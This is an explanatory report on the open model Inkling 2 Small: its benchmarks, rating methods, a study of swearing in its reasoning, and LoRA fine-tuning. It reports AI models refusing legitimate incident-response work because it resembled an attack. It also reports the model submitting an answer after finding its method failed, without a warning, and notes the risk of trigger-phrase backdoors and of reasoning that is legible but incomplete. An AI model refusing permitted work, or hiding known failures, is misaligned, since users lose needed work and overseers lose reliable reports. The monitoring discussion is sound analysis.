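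Artificial Analysis has a second overall measure, the Progress Index, which uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test difficulty and model ability together. On 20 November, the twelve highest-ranked models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* were all Chinese, with scores from 318 to 341. One of them, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 321, though Inkling 2 Small had beaten it on the Intelligence Index.

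Inkling 2 Small may therefore rank lower on the Progress Index, or Artificial Analysis may not yet have moved it from the closed category to the open one. No newer Western model had reached the top twelve by that date, though one could have passed Inkling 2 Small further down the list. The ranking outside China is therefore best treated as a November result. A larger second-generation Inkling could replace this one at the top.

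### The Chinese models

The table compares Inkling 2 Small and Mistral Large 4 with three leading Chinese open models. The prices are averages for a mix of 70% cached input tokens, 20% new input tokens and 10% output tokens.

| Model | Country | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 | $1.54 |
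| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | China | 552 billion | 16 billion | 32.6 | $0.18 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 | $0.90 |
| Inkling 2 Small | US | 594 billion | 17 billion | 30.6 | $0.18 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 26 | At least $0.35 |

The Mistral price is a minimum because it leaves out the charge for cached input.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is the closest match to Inkling 2 Small. It has slightly fewer total and active parameters, costs the same per token and scores two points higher. GLM-5.3 scores about one point higher than Inkling 2 Small, but has more than twice as many active parameters and costs five times as much per token. By these measures, Inkling 2 Small is roughly as efficient as the best Chinese models of its size.

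Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 15 points ahead. Moonshot AI released its weights on 5 November, the day Inkling 2 Small launched, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Most of the gap comes from the two benchmarks of work done through typed commands:

| Benchmark | Weight in index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Inkling 2 Small | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 67% | 13% | 5.4 |
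| Terminal Bench Science 0.1 | 15% | 34% | 5.7% | 4.2 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 37% | 29% | 0.8 |

The first two rows account for almost 10 of the 15 points. The models are much closer at changing existing software projects. DeepSeek's 28% was the highest FrontierCode score of any open model when version 5 of the index launched, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was at most about three points ahead of Inkling 2 Small.

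Kimi K3.1 Pro is also much harder to run. Its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Holding them would take three servers with eight H100 chips each, while one such server can hold Inkling 2 Small. Kimi K3.1 Pro does about six times as much calculation per token as Inkling 2 Small.

Mistral Large 4 uses about three times as much computation per token as Inkling 2 Small and costs $2.06 per index task at high effort, compared with $1.18 for Inkling 2 Small. Mistral's listed prices for output and uncached input are more than twice as high, but its cost per task is only about 75% higher, probably because Inkling 2 Small uses more tokens per task or benefits less from caching.

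### The closed models

When version 5 of the index launched, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, about 27 points more than Inkling 2 Small, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place a day later. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 36, higher than any open model in the table except Kimi K3.1 Pro.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, also among the ten highest-scoring models at launch, cost $0.96 per task, about a fifth less than Inkling 2 Small. The developers of these models don't publish parameter counts, so it is impossible to say how much of their lead comes from size.

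The distance between open and closed models also depends on the tests. In April, the best open models were six points behind GPT-5.5, then the leading closed model. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the old version of the index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Willison wrote in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that no open or soon-to-be-open model had come so close. Days later, the gap on version 5 was 12 points.

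Harder academic and scientific work is a more likely reason for the gap than memorized answers, because the gap is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal Bench Science, whose questions are public. Memorization is still a possible explanation, since more of the new index uses private questions.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also led the open models in Agent Arena, which ranks models using evidence from real sessions with agents, such as users' complaints and corrections, and failed commands. After more than 17,500 sessions, it was thirteenth overall, behind only closed models.

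### The debate over national origin

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that companies should be wary of Chinese open models because future export controls might affect them and because someone could alter a model to leak a company's secrets. He also said that customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare ask above all for "business continuity", because they fear losing access to closed models. Stock has a commercial interest in this argument, since Mistral offers a European alternative.

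The fear of losing access has some basis, but the best-known recent case involved an American company. In June, a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. Stock says this can't happen once a model's weights are public. By the same reasoning, someone who has already downloaded a Chinese model would keep access to it. New rules could still forbid its use or cut off later versions, so the country of origin matters more for future support than for keeping a copy running.

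The worry about leaked secrets is harder to dismiss. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it encounters a particular phrase, and nobody can reliably rule this out by inspecting the weights. Running the model on a network without internet access reduces the risk, but agents often need that access. A developer in any country could do this. A customer who prefers an American or French developer is relying on that company's reputation and on laws the customer can use against it.

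For governments, the argument is often about control. Mistral markets Large 4 as "sovereign AI" and stresses that it trained the model from scratch in Europe. Before releasing the weights, it planned about three weeks of testing with outside groups, including government authorities. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that does much of its work for the US government, praised the option of running the model where clients' rules require their data to stay. But a Chinese open model running on the same servers would also keep the data there. The developer's nationality is decisive only if purchasing rules restrict it.

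People also welcome models such as Inkling because researchers who study or modify weights depend on companies continuing to publish them, and having more suppliers makes that dependence less risky. In an August commentary, the news site Forkast said that Inkling-Small challenged the idea that American labs couldn't or wouldn't compete on openness. It also argued that DeepSeek had a lasting price advantage because of lower computing and labour costs. Inkling 2 Small matches DeepSeek's price, which weakens that argument, though a company can set prices below its costs.

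Others put more weight on the licence and on how well the model works. The European Open Source AI Index, which assesses the openness of AI models, said that Mistral Large 3 filled a gap for high-performance European models and helped with local data governance, but set no new standard for openness despite its Apache 2.0 licence. Maier judged Large 4 "mid-pack", even though it is large, open and European.

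Hugging Face had to make such a choice in July, when OpenAI models breached its servers during testing. Its staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but those refused much of the work because it resembled an attack, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

How much performance a customer loses by excluding Chinese models depends on their hardware. A customer who can run only a model of Inkling 2 Small's size gives up about two index points by choosing it over DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while one with enough servers for Kimi K3.1 Pro gives up 15. For most ordinary coding, a two-point difference matters less than the results of a trial on the customer's own tasks.

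The models are also hard to separate by country. The first Inkling learned from Kimi K2.5's answers, and Weijin Research's *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that it also used a Mixture-of-Experts design from DeepSeek-V3. Inkling 2 Small almost certainly uses Moonshot AI's attention residuals. Borrowing a published design doesn't give its inventor any access to the finished model. Training on another model's answers could pass on some of that model's habits or opinions, but Thinking Machines Lab used little computation for that stage of the first Inkling. It is unclear whether the second generation used such data.

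## Head-to-head comparisons of its designs and documents

Most of the tests described so far check a model's work against a correct answer or a list of requirements. A website or slide deck has no single correct version, and two that both work can still differ greatly in quality. To judge such work, testers often put two models' outputs side by side, ask which is better, and combine many such choices into one rating per model.

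### How Elo ratings work

Elo ratings come from chess. A rating has meaning only in relation to others on the same scale, because the gap between two ratings determines how often the higher-rated model should win:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win 50% of their comparisons. On AA-Briefcase, a test of business documents, Inkling 2 Small is rated 1527 and Inkling-Small 912, a gap of 615 points. Ten to the power of −615/400 is about 0.029, so the newer model should win 1/1.029, or about 97%, of their comparisons. On AA-3D, a test of 3D scenes, Inkling 2 Small leads Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash by 55 points. The same calculation gives 1/1.73, or about 58%, so people choosing between the two would still prefer Gemini's scene about 42% of the time.

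Very large rating gaps are less precise than they look. A 95% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 510 points and a 99% win rate to about 800, so a few unexpected results can change the gap a lot. The 615-point gap is good evidence that Inkling 2 Small nearly always produces the better document, but a gap of 550 or 700 points would mean much the same.

Classic Elo updates the ratings after every game, which makes them depend on the order of play. *Ranking Unraveled*, a paper on ranking language models, lists inconsistent results among the problems with this method. Many testers instead fit all the ratings at once with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength s:

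chance that A beats B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

rating = 400 × log₁₀(s)

Together these two lines produce the Elo formula above. If A wins 75 of 100 comparisons with B, the best estimate is that A is three times as strong as B, which is a gap of 191 points. With many models, a program starts them all at the same strength and repeatedly adjusts the strengths until each model's predicted number of wins matches its actual number.

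The method assumes that one number per model is enough to predict how any two will compare. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the ratings predict that A will beat C about 69% of the time. But voters may prefer A's colourful pages to B's, and B's to C's plain ones, and still choose C's over A's when they see the two side by side.

### Blind votes on Design Arena

Design Arena is a public site where people compare websites, games and other designs made by AI models. According to its *Methodology*, a user enters a request, and the site sends it to four randomly chosen models. The user chooses between the first two designs, then between the other two. Next, the user compares the two winners, then the two losers, and a fifth vote completes the ranking. The site hides the models' names so that voters can't favour a brand, and it counts every vote equally.

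A simple win percentage can mislead because winners go on to meet other winners, so strong models face harder opponents. *Web design* (Rozier, 2026) reproduces the site's combined board for models working as agents, dated 20 November. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol had almost the same rating (1,363 and 1,360), but Claude Fable 5.2 had won 68.8% of its comparisons and GPT-6.1 Sol only 50.0%. GPT-6.1 Sol had presumably met much stronger opponents, which the Bradley-Terry calculation takes into account.

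Thinking Machines Lab reported that Inkling 2 Small had a rating of 1,340 on Design Arena's Website board as of 5 November, just behind Meta's Muse Wonder and Muse Spark. Ratings start at 1,200, and a model rated 1,340 should beat one rated 1,200 about 69% of the time.

That was launch day, so Design Arena must have collected most of the votes before the public could use the model, and there may not have been many. The site treats a rating as preliminary until a model has had about 200 comparisons. With 200 votes against equally good opponents, the 95% margin of error is about 48 points either way, and with 2,000 votes it is about 15. If Inkling 2 Small had only just passed 200, its true rank could be well above or well below the two Meta models. The rating supports the company's claim that the model designs good websites, but it came too early to rank close rivals reliably, and later votes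 will have changed it.

### Business documents on AA-Briefcase

AA-Briefcase covers four long business projects in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the projects contain thousands of source files. For each task, the agent has to search material such as emails, interview transcripts and spreadsheets without internet access, then produce a document, often a memo, presentation or spreadsheet. A model that accepts images can also look at the pages it has made before submitting them, and Inkling 2 Small does this through its image encoder.

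AI models do all the judging. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that they grade each document in two ways. First, they mark it against a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail checks such as whether it uses the right evidence and reaches the right conclusion. Then they compare it with another model's document for the same task, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash, chosen at random, decides each comparison. An older model from each of the same three developers grades the rubric checks.

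Language models can favour writing that resembles their own, and using judges from several developers reduces this bias. Any remaining bias probably worked against Inkling 2 Small, because its rivals in Artificial Analysis's launch comparison come from two of those developers. It still scored 1527, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium reasoning effort (1439) and Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort (1203). These gaps correspond to expected win rates of about 62% and 87%.

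The ratings also allow for judges who choose the worse document by mistake. In the usual form of this correction, p is the expected win rate from the Elo formula and q is the chance that a judge's choice is reliable:

chance that the judge picks A = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

If q were 0.9, a model with an expected win rate of 97% would win only about 88% of the judges' votes. The 97% for Inkling 2 Small against Inkling-Small is therefore an estimate of how often its work is better, and the judges may have disagreed more often than a 97% share of their votes would imply.

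The final rating combines the rubric results with the head-to-head comparisons of analysis and presentation. Inkling 2 Small scored 1634 for analysis and 1564 for presentation but only 1527 overall, so the rubric results must have lowered its rating. It compares better with other models at writing a thorough, professional-looking document than at meeting every specific requirement.

Inkling 2 Small passed 50% of the rubric checks, up from 20% for Inkling-Small, so its documents are more correct as well as more attractive. A rating can rise without a gain in correctness, as it did in the first generation. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found rubric pass rates of 20% for Inkling-Small and 19% for the model it was compared with, apparently the original Inkling. It concluded that Inkling-Small's work was better presented, with little difference in correctness.

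A pass rate of 50% also means that half the checks fail. Someone who asks for a market analysis may get a persuasive report that misses a requirement buried in an email or draws the wrong conclusion from a spreadsheet. The rubric judges can't catch every such error, because they see the submitted document without the source files it cites. They can check that a citation is specific, but not whether the file supports the claim.

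Reasoning effort makes a large difference on this test. In early December, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the board with 1811 at maximum effort, 372 points above its result at medium effort. Inkling 2 Small would be expected to win about 16% of comparisons with the maximum-effort version and about 30% with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much larger Chinese open model that scored 1672. The margins of error for the leading models are about 10 points, so these differences are well beyond chance.

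### 3D scenes and videos made with code

Two more of Artificial Analysis's tests cover the kind of creative work that Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated. In AA-3D, an agent turns a written brief into an interactive 3D scene that runs in a web browser. In Code2Video-AA, a model writes a web page for each of 114 briefs, and software renders each page as a short product or brand video. Neither test counts towards the Intelligence Index.

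Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, judges the videos. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes the AA-3D ratings as based on "blind pairwise votes", which could come from people or AI models. It also describes another test, GDPval-AA, as using blind pairwise comparisons, and a panel of AI models judges that test. Until it is clear who voted, the AA-3D result shouldn't be taken as evidence of what people like.

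The last column of the table gives the expected win rate for Inkling 2 Small, calculated from the ratings.

| Test | Inkling 2 Small | Opponent | Opponent's rating | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-3D | 1021 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 1033 | 48% |
| AA-3D | 1021 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 966 | 58% |
| AA-3D | 1021 | Inkling | 583 | 93% |
| Code2Video-AA | 1020 | Qwen3.8 Max | 1021 | 50% |
| Code2Video-AA | 1020 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 899 | 67% |
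| Code2Video-AA | 1020 | Inkling | 467 | 96% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 beats Inkling 2 Small on both tests. But on AA-3D, Inkling 2 Small beats Claude Haiku 5.5, which scores five points higher on the Intelligence Index. Inkling 2 Small also beats Gemini 3.8 Flash on both tests, though the two are level on the index. Visual design therefore seems to be one of its strengths, which the index barely reflects.

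Inkling 2 Small's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash is more convincing on Code2Video-AA, because the gap is wider and any bias the Google judge has towards Google's models would have reduced it. However, relying on one judge means that its biases affect every result. If Gemini 4 Argon favors fast cuts and large text, a model that produces them will rank higher even if most customers would find the videos tiring.

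### What voters notice and what they miss

Pass-or-fail checks can confirm that a page loads, a button works and the text includes the product's price. They are much worse at detecting a cramped layout or a colour scheme that makes the text tiring to read. People notice these flaws at once, but often cannot state a rule for them. Comparisons can also separate two models that both pass every check, and choosing between two designs is usually easier than giving each a consistent mark out of ten.

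But a voter who spends a minute with each design will mostly judge what is visible. An online shop with a beautiful front page that loses orders at checkout will probably beat a plain one that works, unless the voter tries to buy something. The voter is even less likely to notice that a page is unusable with a screen reader, or that its code will be hard to change later. FrontierCode's maintainability standard and Terminal-Bench's strict checks cover some of these faults, so head-to-head votes and these benchmarks are most useful together.

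In a related field, appearance had a large effect on votes. *3D Arena* (2025) collected 123,243 votes from 8,096 people on 3D objects that AI models had generated from pictures. Objects with a textured surface had a 144-point advantage over those without one, equal to winning about 70% of comparisons. The voters weren't necessarily mistaken, because texture is an advantage in a game or film. But the votes would be a poor guide for someone who wants to 3D-print the object, since only its shape matters for printing.

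### Why ratings change and can't be compared across boards

A model's rating can change while the model stays the same. Design Arena's *Changelog* (2025) records frequent additions and removals, including six models that the site dropped on one day in October 2025 as "bottom performers". Suppose a board has three models rated 1,400, 1,200 and 1,000, and keeps the average at 1,200. If it removes the weakest, the other two each drop 100 points, to 1,300 and 1,100, without losing any votes, and the gap between them stays the same. Later that month, the site also corrected an error in its ranking method, and such corrections can change ratings too.

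Artificial Analysis reduces this problem on AA-Briefcase by fixing the score of one model, GPT-5.5 at medium effort, at 1000. New models can then change an existing model's rank without shifting the whole scale. Inkling 2 Small's score of 1527 means it should beat GPT-5.5 at that setting about 95% of the time, and this will stay roughly true as the leaderboard grows.

Each board has its own scale, tasks and judges, so the same number can mean different things on different boards. Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 1,363 on Design Arena's combined agent board, 1,781 at maximum effort on AA-Briefcase, and 1,713 on Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026), where voters compare designs for real client briefs. Inkling 2 Small's ratings of 1,340 for websites and 1,021 on AA-3D therefore don't show that it is better at web design than at 3D work. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the news site IT之家, gives the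 same warning about Arena, another site that ranks models by blind votes, and advises readers to treat gaps within the margin of error as ties.

Elo ratings also don't show whether any of the work is good enough to use, because even the best of a poor group gets a high rating. Contra Labs deals with this by entering human designs in the same votes. The human designs are rated 1739, only 26 points above Claude Fable 5.2, so voters should prefer them to Claude's about 54% of the time.

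## What its reasoning shows during long tasks

Benchmarks and votes mostly measure finished work. The reasoning an agent writes as it works, which most users never see, can show where a task went wrong. On 6 November, the day after the launch, Connor Frank of the testing company Vals AI published *Inkling 2 Small: An Inkling of Profanity* (2026), a search of the model's reasoning for swear words. Swear words are easy to count, and the search found some revealing moments in long runs.

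### How Vals AI searched the runs

Frank ran Inkling 2 Small through Thinking Machines Lab's own service at default settings. The study covers 2,655 runs on 13 benchmarks, where a run is one attempt at one task. The search included all the model's reasoning and messages, but left out the commands it sent to its tools and the results they returned, so that a curse in someone else's source code would not count as the model's own.

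The main count covered the word "fuck" and its variants. It excluded the programming language "brainfuck", a gene called "FucK" and spellings censored with an asterisk. A second list covered other swearing, such as "shit" and "wtf", and matched only whole words that weren't code or names.

The main word appeared in 50 runs, or 1.9%. Nearly all of them came from five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Runs searched | Runs with the word | Share |
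|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 200 | 20 | 10.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 70 | 5 | 7.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 198 | 9 | 4.5% |
| SRE Bench | 262 | 10 | 3.8% |
| Code Migration | 60 | 2 | 3.3% |
| Eight others combined | 1,865 | 4 | 0.2% |

These five also have the longest runs, averaging between 338 and 1,180 steps. All 50 runs that contained the word lasted at least 100 steps, and 48 of them lasted at least 200. The word appeared in 29 of the 370 runs of 500 steps or more (about 8%) and in 21 of the 2,285 shorter runs (about 1%).

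Some of this difference arises because longer runs give the word more chances to appear. If it had a one in 10,000 chance of appearing at each step, it would turn up in about 1% of 100-step runs and almost 10% of 1,000-step runs. But with a constant chance, it would be equally common in both halves of a run, and 95 of the 112 replies with swearing came in the second half. The model therefore seems more likely to swear as a run goes on, though some of those 112 replies may come from the same few runs.

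The number of runs in which the word appears is a much steadier measure than the total number of uses. The word appeared 316 times, but two runs that got stuck in loops account for 241 of those. The other 48 runs contain 75 uses, an average of about 1.6 each. The total also depends heavily on the counting rules. In one run the model wrote the censored spelling 787 times and the full word five times, so counting both would have more than tripled the total.

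Vals AI published traces, the step-by-step records of what the model wrote, for the 37 runs from public benchmarks, so anyone can check those runs. The other 13 runs come from private benchmarks, and Vals AI gives only counts for them.

Five days later, Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F\*ck?* (2026) extended the search to 102 models and 200,353 runs. Only 14 models wrote any swear word. Inkling 2 Small did so in 4.8% of its runs, second to Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro at 8.2%. The 4.8% is higher than the 1.9% in the first study mainly because the second study also counted milder words.

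Six models wrote the main word, all released in mid-July 2026 or later. The cause is unclear. RL rewards results, so the wording of a model's reasoning can drift unless the developer also trains for style. The first Inkling, for example, began dropping grammatical words. Some of the 88 models that showed no swearing may have sworn in their original reasoning, since several developers of closed models show customers a summary instead.

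### Whether swearing predicts failure

Frank writes that swearing "doesn't predict failure". The news site TechSpot drew nearly the opposite conclusion in its headline, *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026). The same figures support both statements because the statements concern different questions.

Of the 50 runs with the main swear word, 48 had a grade, and 46 of those (96%) failed, compared with about 75% of all graded runs. A random sample of 48 graded runs would have about 36 failures on average, and the chance of 46 or more would be roughly one in 7,000.

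But 96% of the failed runs contained no swearing. An alarm that went off whenever an agent swore would usually be right, but it would miss nearly all failures. It would be useless as the only check on an agent's work, because the absence of swearing would be almost no reassurance.

Even the 96% failure rate overstates how much a supervisor learns from the word, because swearing is concentrated in the benchmarks with the longest runs, and some of these are very hard for Inkling 2 Small. It succeeds on 13% of Terminal-Bench 4.0 attempts in tests by Artificial Analysis, and on about 6% of Terminal Bench Science by the developer's figures. Of the 50 runs, 14 came from these two benchmarks. At those success rates, 12 or 13 would be expected to fail even if swearing were unrelated to the outcome.

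Run length causes the same problem. Difficult tasks are more likely to end in failure, and they tend to produce long runs because the agent keeps trying. Longer runs give the model more chances to swear. Frank acknowledges that length and benchmark overlap, so the study can't separate their effects on swearing. A fairer test would compare runs of similar length on the same task, with and without the word. Vals AI's 198 runs on Terminal-Bench 4.0 may provide some of the data, since they are enough for three attempts at each of its 66 tasks. But only nine of those runs contain swearing, so the result would be very uncertain.

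### Mistakes, loops and giving up

The traces are more informative than the counts. In one Terminal-Bench Science task, the model had to simulate a crack in silicon, but its computing jobs kept dying for no apparent reason. It eventually found that its own cleanup command had been stopping them, and wrote "I KILLED IT MYSELF!!!" Someone who saw only the final result might have blamed the server or the difficulty of the physics.

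The model also swore when it seemed to be making progress. In a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task about recovering the training data behind a faulty pretraining run, it wrote "FINALLY I UNDERSTAND THE TASK" at step 564 of 707. If that was true, it had misunderstood the task for about four-fifths of the run. It may also have been wrong again, since its confidence doesn't show that its reasoning was correct.

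The largest count came from a task to work out an asteroid's orbit. In a single reply, the model repeated the same few sentences for more than 500,000 characters, about the length of a novel. It continued for another 37 steps until the context was full. A run to repair a risk-scoring program ended in the same way. *Sweary AI* (Wilton, 2026), a post on a blog about strong language, describes a failed run in which the model kept repeating "THE RESULT IS THE RESULT".

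Language models are prone to such loops because they predict each token from the text so far. Once a sentence has appeared several times, another copy becomes a likely continuation, and each new copy makes the next more likely. To break the pattern, the model needs a strong enough signal from elsewhere, such as an unexpected tool result. Context compaction might also help by removing the repeated text, but a summary that kept the idea the model was stuck on could restart the loop.

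Two runaway runs in 2,655 is less than 0.1%. This is a minimum, because Frank found them by searching for swearing, and a model can just as easily get stuck repeating polite sentences. Measuring how often Inkling 2 Small loops would require searching for repetition itself.

In another Terminal-Bench Science task, the model had to locate damage in a metal or composite plate from a single inspection with guided waves, which travel along the plate and change when they meet a flaw. At step 514 of 527 it wrote "IT'S NOT WORKING. NOTHING WORKS.", but it submitted its answer twelve steps later.

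This complicates Thinking Machines Lab's claim that Inkling 2 Small checks its work without being asked. The model apparently checked and found that its method had failed, but submitted the result anyway. On a benchmark this is sensible, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a missing one. In a real inspection, the customer would need a plain warning that the answer was unreliable. One run can't show how often the model gives up like this, or how often it tells the user about the problem.

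### What such text can and cannot show

These passages can read as frustration, relief or despair. Wilton points out that the models swear in the same kinds of situations as people, but leaves open whether this reflects some form of consciousness or just statistically likely wording.

Predicting likely words is enough to explain the swearing. Models learn from large amounts of human writing, and people often swear when they write about software that won't work, so a curse is a plausible next word after hundreds of steps of error messages. A model could write it with or without feelings, so we can't tell from the words alone whether Inkling 2 Small has them.

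In the run with 787 censored curses, the model was rebuilding pixterm, a program that draws pictures in a text window, and couldn't match the colour of a pixel. People replace a letter with an asterisk to avoid offending readers, but few people would ever see the model's reasoning. The habit therefore looks more like a convention copied from human writing than a direct expression of an inner state. Better evidence about feelings would have to come from something other than the model's choice of words, such as measurements of its internal activity.

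A supervisor who reads that the model's own command killed its jobs can fix the command, whether or not the model was upset. In the plate inspection, a monitoring program would have had twelve steps in which to pause the run and ask a person for help. In the asteroid task, a simple check for repeated sentences could have stopped the run long before the context filled up. According to TechSpot, Frank told *The Economist* that models swear "mostly to themselves", so someone who reads only the messages to the user will miss most of these signs.

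Thinking Machines Lab makes the same case for readable reasoning in its post on Inkling 2 Mini, which can do more reasoning without writing it down because its middle layers repeat. The company tested the effect on a separate research model with a variable number of repetitions. With more repetitions, the written reasoning became shorter but stayed legible. This is encouraging for models of that design, but it is little evidence about Inkling 2 Small, which sometimes becomes incoherent when it writes at enormous length.

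Legible reasoning can also be incomplete. A model may write a plausible explanation for an action without mentioning something that influenced the choice. The swearing study doesn't test for this, and looking for deliberate deception or sabotage requires experiments designed to do so.

A developer could probably remove the swearing by penalizing it during RL. This would make the traces more pleasant to read, but the model might keep making the same mistakes without swearing. People running long tasks would also lose one of the few signs of trouble that a simple program can easily detect, which is more useful to them than a calm log of failed work.

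### The Fledge-Alpha trial and users' reports

Thinking Machines Lab ran a public trial on OpenCode under the name Fledge-Alpha. Trials like this can reveal problems that benchmarks miss, because users change their minds, leave out important details and object when an agent edits the wrong file.

The trial shows that the company sought experience outside its own tests, but it is very weak public evidence about the finished model. The company doesn't say how many users took part, what share of the changes they accepted or what they complained about. The trial also used early checkpoints, so later training may have fixed some faults and introduced others. The launch post describes improvements in usability over the first Inkling but doesn't link them to anything users reported.

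Since the weights came out, enthusiasts have mostly reported how fast Inkling 2 Small runs on their machines. RigBase's 13 measurements are useful for choosing hardware, but they don't measure whether the model repeats itself, which is possible even at 30 tokens per second. Park's token count for Korean text is more reliable than most user reports because anyone can repeat it, but it measures the tokenizer, not the model's behavior on long tasks.

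Reports about the model's behaviour are scarce because few people own a computer that can hold a 393-gigabyte model, and those who do often run heavily compressed copies. If such a copy loops or stops before finishing a task, compression may be part of the cause. To be comparable with Vals AI's results, a report would need to include the exact version, the harness and the effort setting.

More people can run Inkling 2 Mini than Inkling 2 Small, and complaints about Mini have appeared sooner. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that Mini beats the similar-sized Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks, but ranked below it in the first independent test of real coding work, where Mini read the code but didn't edit any files. This is a good reason to try Mini on real tasks before relying on its scores. It isn't evidence that Inkling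 2 Small has the same fault, because Small has a different design and five times as many active parameters.

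## Fine-tuning on Tinker and what it costs

Anyone can fine-tune Inkling 2 Small on Tinker, which dropped its waiting list in December 2025, according to *Tinker*, Thinking Machines Lab's general-release announcement.

Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes how the company and its customers divide the work. The customer keeps the data and writes the training loop, the program that determines what the model trains on, how to score it and when to stop. The company runs the GPUs, schedules the work and handles hardware failures. *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that several other companies will tune a model on a customer's data but don't give the customer control over the loop. Their approach is simpler, but it rules out training methods the provider hasn't thought of.

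### One training step

Suppose an insurer has 2,000 old claim files, each with a summary by an experienced claims handler, and wants the model to write summaries in the same way. The insurer's program controls Tinker through four functions.

It starts by sending a batch of, say, 40 files and their summaries with the function forward_backward. Tinker runs the model over the batch and finds the probability it gave to each token the handler actually wrote. A loss function turns these probabilities into one number, which training tries to reduce. The usual choice for this kind of task is cross-entropy:

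loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the i-th token in the summary. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30, so unlikely tokens have the most influence. Customers can use a ready-made loss function or write their own. The insurer might write one that counts errors in sums of money ten times as heavily as other errors.

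The same call then computes the gradients. For each trainable parameter, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. The parameters change only when the program calls optim_step, which moves each one a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The customer sets the learning rate, which controls the distance. A rate that is too high can damage skills the model already has, and one that is too low wastes money.

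Every so often, the program calls `sample` to have the model summarize files that weren't in the training data. If these summaries stop improving while the training loss keeps falling, the model is probably memorizing the examples, and the insurer should stop training. The last function, `save_state`, stores a checkpoint so that the insurer can resume the run later or return to an earlier version.

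In reinforcement learning, the program first calls `sample` to generate attempts, scores them with the customer's grader, and sends the attempts and scores to `forward_backward`. Tinker needs no information about how the grader works.

### Low-rank adaptation

Tinker fine-tunes models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that Hu and colleagues published in 2022. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* explains that Tinker does not support full fine-tuning, which applies to the whole service and therefore to Inkling 2 Small. Full fine-tuning would adjust all 594 billion of the model's parameters, so every customer would need a separate copy of the whole model.

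LoRA leaves the model's original matrices unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller ones to each. DantinoX's *LoRA Fine-Tuning*, a tutorial for a model-training toolkit, gives the formula:

W′ = W + (α / r) × A × B

W is an original matrix with d rows and k columns. A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The customer chooses the rank r, and the fixed number α sets the strength of the addition. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as before. Training changes only A and B.

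If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it has about 16.8 million parameters. At rank 32, which is Tinker's default according to the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, A and B together have 262,144, or 1.6% as many. The share can be lower for a whole model, and is about 0.2% in DantinoX's tutorial. At that share, the add-on matrices for Inkling 2 Small, together called an adapter, would have about 1.2 billion parameters. The adapter would take 2.4 GB at 16 bits per parameter, compared with 393 GB for the official model files.

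The saving limits what training can change. For example, if a rank-1 adapter has 1 and 2 in A, and 3, 0 and −1 in B, their product has the rows (3, 0, −1) and (6, 0, −2). Whatever values training gives A and B, one row will always be a multiple of the other. At rank 32, the change is a sum of 32 such products, which allows much more variety but still far less than changing every parameter independently.

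According to Thinking Machines Lab, LoRA does as well as full fine-tuning in RL and in supervised training on small to medium datasets, but learns less efficiently on datasets too large for the adapter's capacity. RL probably needs little capacity because each attempt provides only a score to learn from, whereas a written example provides a target for every token. The University of Virginia course recommends ranks of 8 to 16 for RL and small datasets, and 64 or 128 for large ones.

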